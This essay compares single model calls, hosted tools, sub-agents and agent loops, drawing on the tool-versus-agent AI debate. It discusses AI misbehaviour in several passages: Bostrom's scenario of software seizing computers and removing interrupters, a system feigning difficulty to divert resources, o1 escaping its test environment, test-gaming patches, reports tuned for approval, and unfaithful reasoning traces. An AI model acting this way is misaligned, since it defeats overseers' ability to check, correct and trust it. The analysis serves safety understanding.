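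ARC Prize now plans to publish results from both harnesses, clearly labeled. It also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model run code. Astra wrote programs for individual games, including a maze solver and a program that predicted how patrols would move. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no such help.

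### What to record before calling a system "single call"

A comparison between a "single call" and an agent loop should record at least the following:

| Record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Requests sent, including approvals and returned function results | A system looks simpler because the customer turned approvals off |
| Model, mode and effort setting, and what each setting changes | "More thinking" turns out to mean 16 agents instead of 4 |
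| Number of agents and separate attempts, or a note that the provider doesn't disclose them | One side gets several tries and the other gets one |
| Tools turned on, websites permitted and approval rules | Two similar requests give the model very different access |
| Tool calls billed, as well as those listed in the reply | Five visible calls stand for 21 |
| New input, cached input, output and reasoning tokens for all agents, with the total cost | A seven-word question hides 11,014 input tokens |
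| What the system keeps between steps | Better memory looks like better reasoning |

Cloudflare's thermodynamics sample is a call with hosted sub-agents, though at a glance it looks like an ordinary model call. The request enabled no tools, and the reply contains a single message and no tool calls. Only the model's name and xAI's guide to the effort setting show that four agents worked on the request. A study that used this sample as the non-agentic side of a comparison would be mislabeling a multi-agent system.

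When a provider hides the agents, the bill is the customer's most complete record. xAI charges for every agent's tokens and tool calls, so a researcher can still compare the two designs at equal cost, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rules require when an evaluator declares money as the resource. But the bill doesn't show what the agents did with their access. A tool call costs half a cent whether a sub-agent uses it to look up the date or to send part of the customer's prompt to a search engine.

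## Whether a long-reasoning call still counts as a tool

The argument over tools and agents is older than large language models. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why the charity evaluator GiveWell would not recommend the institute, a charity concerned with the risks of superhuman AI. One of his objections was that the institute assumed any very capable AI would be an agent, although most software works as a tool.

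### Reporting a plan and carrying it out

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can then take it, change the settings or ignore it. He illustrated the difference between tools and agents with two short programs. Both first calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given existing data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool explains the result to the user, including the action's predicted effects and the alternatives that scored well.

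Under this definition, the amount of searching doesn't matter, because both programs search in the first step. A closed call that uses 30,000 tokens on the billing script still ends by reporting a proposed fix to a person, so it is a tool. A call with hosted tools fits neither program. When the model runs the failing test, it acts to finish its calculation, and the result adds to the data it started with.

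Yudkowsky (2012) replied on the institute's behalf in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that reporting a plan is harder than it sounds. A chess computer may base its recommended move on a search through billions of move sequences, which nobody can read as an explanation. If a system recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check that the protein will fold as predicted.

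Rewarding the system for accurate predictions can go wrong too. Yudkowsky borrows a commenter's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that the case is hopeless, the patient gives up, and the prediction comes true.

Karnofsky has a good answer for the billing script, because the shop can run the failing test on the proposed fix, whatever went on in the trace. Yudkowsky's objection is stronger for requests where checking an answer is nearly as hard as finding it. It also applies more to language models than to route planners, because developers train language models partly on people's ratings. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, with later additions), Gwern notes that raters easily accept fluent but wrong answers. A model can therefore learn to write reports that people approve of, whether or not the reports are accurate.

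People also stop checking a tool's output once they trust it. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post described writing programs that answer a question and then, once the answers prove reliable, letting them act with as little human input as possible. A team does the same when it turns off approvals for a remote server after a month without trouble.

### Plans that come out of a search

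The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought the calculation itself could be dangerous. In a passage from his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that Gwern quotes, a programmer specifies what counts as success and leaves the software to find a solution. Capable enough software may also plan its search, including what data to gather and how to use its computing power. Bostrom worried that such a plan might begin by acquiring more computers and eliminating anyone who could interrupt, and that the software might then carry it out. If a tool needs a search that powerful, he thought, it would be better to build an agent openly, so programmers could more easily see what determines its output.

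A reasoning model partly fits this description, since it decides what to try first and how long to continue. But it also needs a way to carry out its plans. In a closed call, it can only write text up to a fixed limit, so the only extra resource it can take is the rest of its token allowance. With a hosted shell and network access, it could carry out at least the start of a plan before anyone looked.

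When an online reading group discussed Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence 16*, one participant defended tools by pointing to constraint solvers, which look for values that satisfy a list of conditions. Anyone can pause such a program and predict its next steps. The participant suspected that only opaque searches, such as those using neural networks, could produce an agent by accident. This defence doesn't cover reasoning models, because they are neural networks.

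Another participant's defence fits them better. This participant would let a system answer one question on a fixed energy budget and then halt. The limit was meant to make the system safe whatever its goals, by denying it the means to do harm. A token limit on a closed call works in much the same way. A critic replied that the system might pretend a question was too hard and use the spare energy for something else. To pursue such a scheme over several closed calls, a model would have to carry its plans from one call to the next, so it matters whether the provider keeps the reasoning between requests.

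*Tools want to become agents* gives a simpler reason why tools may not stay tools. If someone asks a tool for the best plan that uses the resources they have, the most effective resource may be the tool itself. For the billing script, the plan could be as ordinary as "Give me access to the database and I'll find the bad record." That may be sound advice, but the shop can still refuse it. The argument helps predict what users will end up doing, but it doesn't show that the call giving the advice was an agent.

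### Choosing one's own computations

Gwern gave two reasons why agents would outcompete tools. One is that people are slow. If a person accounts for a share h of the total time and the machine's part becomes s times as fast, the whole process becomes

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, and it means that the overall speed-up can never exceed 1/h. Suppose the model takes 3 minutes to write a fix and the shop takes 12 minutes to review it. An instant model would make the process only 1.25 times as fast, while removing the review would make it five times as fast.

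Gwern's other reason is that systems often get better results when they choose how to compute than when they follow a fixed procedure. A system can choose which parts of its input to concentrate on, how long to keep computing and which data to learn from, as well as what to do in the outside world. Reasoning models came years after the essay first appeared, but they fit its argument closely because they direct their own search.

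Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is never worse than the best tool, because an agent can always choose to just answer. If this held at every budget, the measured gap could never be negative. But the proof assumes that the agent has had enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and real agents may not have. When Shen and colleagues kept prompting the web agent to reconsider, it eventually replaced correct answers with wrong ones.

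A defender of tools can reply that Gwern's list combines choices with very different consequences, such as which words a translation program concentrates on and which target an autonomous drone selects. If both systems are agents to some degree, the term "agent" is of little use to a cautious buyer. Gwern argues that there is no sharp boundary between an algorithm and its environment, only many layers between them. But a buyer can still limit how many of those layers a system may act on before a person checks it, and a closed call acts only on its own text.

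Gwern's remarks about Google Maps are harder to answer. Drivers follow its directions, which changes the traffic, and Google receives data about the results and presumably adjusts the service so that people use it more. A single request for directions looks like a tool, but the whole service may steer behaviour over time. An AI company that trained each new model on customers' reactions to the previous model's replies would do something similar, even if every reply came from a closed call.

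### Bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) criticised the habit of picturing advanced AI as the mind of a single agent, a picture that began as an idealised model of human decision makers. He proposed thinking of it as a collection of services. As an analogy, Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) points out that the human body has to run, lift and fight, but people built the car, the crane and the gun as separate machines. Similarly, a service that ran presidential campaigns could not design a rocket.

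Drexler expected narrow tools to win economically despite the benefits of agency. Bostrom had already given the main counterargument, which is that the economy contains too many different tasks for anyone to write special software for each, and that some tasks would change before the software was ready.

Bostrom was closer to the truth on this point, since the model that repairs the billing script can also draft a campaign plan. In *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, an undated forum discussion, one contributor judged both sides of the 2012 debate fairly wrong. Single systems had become much more general than the tool side would have predicted, but they were still "extremely non-agentic". The contributor expected systems to become more agentic, and coding agents such as Codex show that they have.

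Drexler's idea still works if we apply it to the request instead of the model. The customer can limit the task, the number of tokens, the tools and the permitted websites. Within those limits, even a very general model can provide a narrow service, so how tool-like a call is depends partly on its settings.

### Trying candidates and steering the world

*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) distinguishes two processes that people call optimisation. In selection, a system constructs a candidate, finds out how good it is and tries again, and only the final output matters. In control, a system gets a single path through the world, and every decision along it matters. Demski's main example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which cannot go back and try another approach.

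The written search in the game of 24 is selection, because trying 8 + 8 = 16 and abandoning it uses only a few tokens and leaves the puzzle unchanged. Rewriting the billing script in a temporary container is also selection, because the model can discard a failed version. But testing the script by sending a real refund is control, because the money leaves the shop's account whether or not the model learns anything from the test.

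Demski makes this point with the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a gambler chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler learns something from each pull but also wins or loses real money. Whether a tool call counts as selection or control therefore depends on whether somebody can undo its effects.

Selection and control often occur together. A chess program uses selection inside control when it searches through many possible moves before making one it can't take back. A reasoning model in a customer's loop works the same way. An efficient search also contains some control, because each evaluation uses computing power that the system can't recover. Even a closed call therefore includes some control, though only over its own token budget. For example, a model that has used 20,000 of its 30,000 tokens on a wrong idea can return to the start of the problem, but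 it can't get the tokens back.

Demski also warns against confusing the map with the territory. A search inside a system chooses what looks best according to the system's picture of the world. If a closed call returns a billing script as working, the script works in the model's picture of the shop's computer, but that picture may not include the refund with no currency code.

Demski ends by suggesting that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system. This fits model calls well. A shop that looks at one closed call sees a search that ends in a proposal, but if it looks at a year of calls, where each request depends on the results of the last, it may see a process that steers the business.

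### Long reasoning without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 2025) proposes "Scientist AI", a system that would reason extensively without being an agent. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both parts would explicitly account for uncertainty. The system would be trained to explain the world, not to act in it or please people.

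If the proposal works, a long trace isn't evidence of agency. But today's reasoning models differ from the proposed system because developers reward them for reaching correct results. Gwern's essay also suggests an objection to the proposal, which is that a system that can't act to gather data may learn more slowly than one that can.

Other researchers describe agency as a matter of degree. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel (2025) use four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (how much a system can affect its environment), goal complexity and generality. A closed call to a current reasoning model would rank high on generality but very low on efficacy. Calling it just a "tool" or an "agent" would hide that difference.

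### Five tests

These arguments suggest five questions to ask about any request. The table answers them for a reasoning model in each of the four arrangements.

| Test | Closed call | Hosted tools | Hosted sub-agents | Customer's agent loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the next step? | The model, but every step is text | The model | Several model instances | The model, though the customer's program can block it |
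| What can change before a person sees the reply? | Nothing outside the provider's computers | Temporary files or outside services, depending on permissions | The same, through any agent with access | Real files and anything else the sandbox and approval rules allow |
| Does anything persist afterwards? | The reply and any reasoning the provider keeps | Also changes to outside services, and files until the provider deletes them | The same, for every agent | Changed files and the session's history |
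| Did training reward reaching goals? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can anyone inspect the steps? | The provider can read the trace, but the customer may get only a summary | The customer can also see tool calls | The customer may see only the leader's tool calls | The customer can log every action, but the trace may still be hidden |

Karnofsky would treat the steps a model chooses within a closed call as calculation, while Gwern would treat them as action. Both descriptions are accurate, but the difference matters much more to someone who worries about what a capable planner might come up with than to someone who worries only about what a system can do before a person intervenes. With hosted sub-agents, the model may also decide how many other instances join the search.

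A closed call changes nothing before it replies, but that can be too reassuring. A commenter on Karnofsky's post pointed out that people may follow a complicated plan without understanding it and so bring about something they never meant to approve. Gwern cites Stuart Armstrong's related point that a system's summary may leave out an important drawback. For example, a proposed fix for the billing script could pass the failing test and still charge some customers twice. The shop has a chance to notice this when it reviews the fix, and a better chance if the fix is short and easy to read.

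Hosted tools vary too much for a single verdict. A call that uses a code interpreter without network access has little more effect than a closed call, but a remote server that can place orders gives the model as much power over them as a customer-run loop with the same permissions would.

**Persistence.** An ordinary closed call doesn't change the model's weights, and when it ends, the model does nothing until the next request. One participant in the reading group defined a tool as a system that always waits and does nothing by default, which fits a closed call. Another objected that the difference between tools and agents mostly disappears once someone starts the tool. The objection is stronger if the provider keeps the reasoning for later requests, because the model can then continue an old search instead of starting a new one.

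The **training** entry is the same in every column because customers can use the same trained model in all four arrangements. People disagree about what the training implies. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven and more like agents. It cites a case in which OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

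The case is good evidence that a model trained to get results may use a method nobody asked for, but o1 needed tools to do so. In a call without tools, the same tendency might lead a model to write a patch that detects the failing test and returns the expected answer without fixing the script.

Rewarding a model for correct answers also doesn't prove that it pursues goals of its own. One participant in the reading group noted that a search procedure may find an agent whose goals differ from those the procedure was meant to serve. Training is such a procedure, but the reward alone isn't enough to determine whether it has produced such an agent. This test can therefore distinguish between ways of training models, but not between the four arrangements.

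A closed call is harder to inspect than its limited power might suggest. In a customer-run loop, the customer can log the model's actions without relying on the model's account of them. A closed call has no actions to log apart from the reply, so the main record of how the model reached its answer is the reasoning trace, which the provider may hide.

### How much the trace reveals

People argued about the readability of AI reasoning before reasoning models arrived. In a 2023 post on language model capabilities, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that better language model agents could be good for safety, because they consist of parts that solve tasks people can understand and that communicate in ways people can follow.

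In the comments on the post, a critic predicted that developers would train models more on complete tasks, so that the planning would happen inside the model and the written reasoning would become a less faithful record of it. The critic also doubted that outer programs such as Auto-GPT, which had a model break a task into parts, improved performance much beyond good prompting.

Another participant gave Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft, as a counterexample. Experiments showed that the separate parts of its scaffold mattered. This participant expected scaffolds to succeed at many tasks before anyone trained a model to do them alone. Roughly this happened later in competitive programming, where o3's own checks replaced much of o1-ioi's pipeline.

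Christiano guessed that training on complete tasks would make at most a marginal difference to performance. He was willing to bet that the gaps between quick answers, written reasoning and tool use would grow. He also thought there was a 50% chance that splitting a task among calls, each with only part of the context, would help about as much as written reasoning.

The critic was right that training would absorb much of the planning, and reinforcement learning has made far more than a marginal difference. Christiano was right that models would keep using steps that at least look readable. Tools have also remained useful, as they were for the small Qwen3 models on questions that required web searches.

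Both sides expected written reasoning to become less faithful. Christiano reasoned that a more capable model can answer a question of fixed difficulty without writing out the steps. Its written reasoning may then have little to do with how it found the answer.

Most language models do a limited amount of computation for each token, so they have to write down intermediate results when a calculation takes many dependent steps. The trace for a hard problem therefore probably contains much of the reasoning that produced the answer. This would no longer hold for models that search in hidden states, because they can carry intermediate results forward without writing them down.

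Tests have found that traces leave out things that affected the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions and found that when the model used a hint, its trace didn't mention it more often than not. OpenAI said in September 2026 that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, meaning that someone who reads the model's reasoning is less able to tell what it is doing.

A trace can still expose a bad plan or a mistaken assumption. But a trace with nothing suspicious in it is only weak evidence that the answer is sound, and a customer who sees only a summary has even less evidence. For the billing script, running the test is a better check than reading the trace.

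### Which costs to compare

The best argument for still calling a closed call a tool is that the model works from a fixed prompt, changes nothing outside the provider's computers before a person reads the reply, and then stops. Karnofsky's definition doesn't limit how much calculation the model does before the report. Anyone who accepts that definition can compare a closed call directly with an agent loop, as long as the price of the closed call includes the whole trace. In the invented repair example, the gap between the cautious design and the loop then falls from 20 points to 5.

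The comparison should also include the person's time. Suppose it costs $1 to check each proposed repair. A closed call that costs $0.32 and succeeds 75% of the time then costs

($0.32 + $1.00) / 0.75 = $1.76

per repaired program. The cached loop, which succeeds 80% of the time, costs about $1.72 if a person checks its results too, but only $0.47 if nobody does. Almost all of the possible saving comes from removing the person, and hardly any from moving the search out of the trace and into a loop. This is the pressure that Gwern described, measured in money instead of time.

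The best argument against calling a long-reasoning call a tool is that the model plans its own search, after training that rewarded it for reaching results. The customer may be unable to read the trace where this planning happens, and the answer may be hard for anyone to check. If this kind of planning is the danger, it is already present in a closed call, though an agent loop gives the model more power.

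On this view, the 5-point gap measures only what the loop adds, not the performance lost by avoiding agency, because both designs contain the same planner. To find how much performance is lost by avoiding the planner, we would have to compare the reasoning model in a loop (80%) with the ordinary model in a single call (60%). That gap is 20 points, the same as before reasoning models arrived.

The first view seems right for work like the billing script, where a person can easily check the result and the main concern is what the system might change. The second becomes more persuasive as answers get harder to check, because a person's approval provides less protection.

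Neither view supports treating a call as the cautious option if its hosted tools can change outside services. In that case the provider is running an agent loop, so comparing it with a customer-run loop shows which loop performs better or costs less. A call whose only tool is a code interpreter without network access is a reasonable exception. It can count as a tool in a comparison of effects if its cost includes every code run and its score is reported separately from the closed call's.
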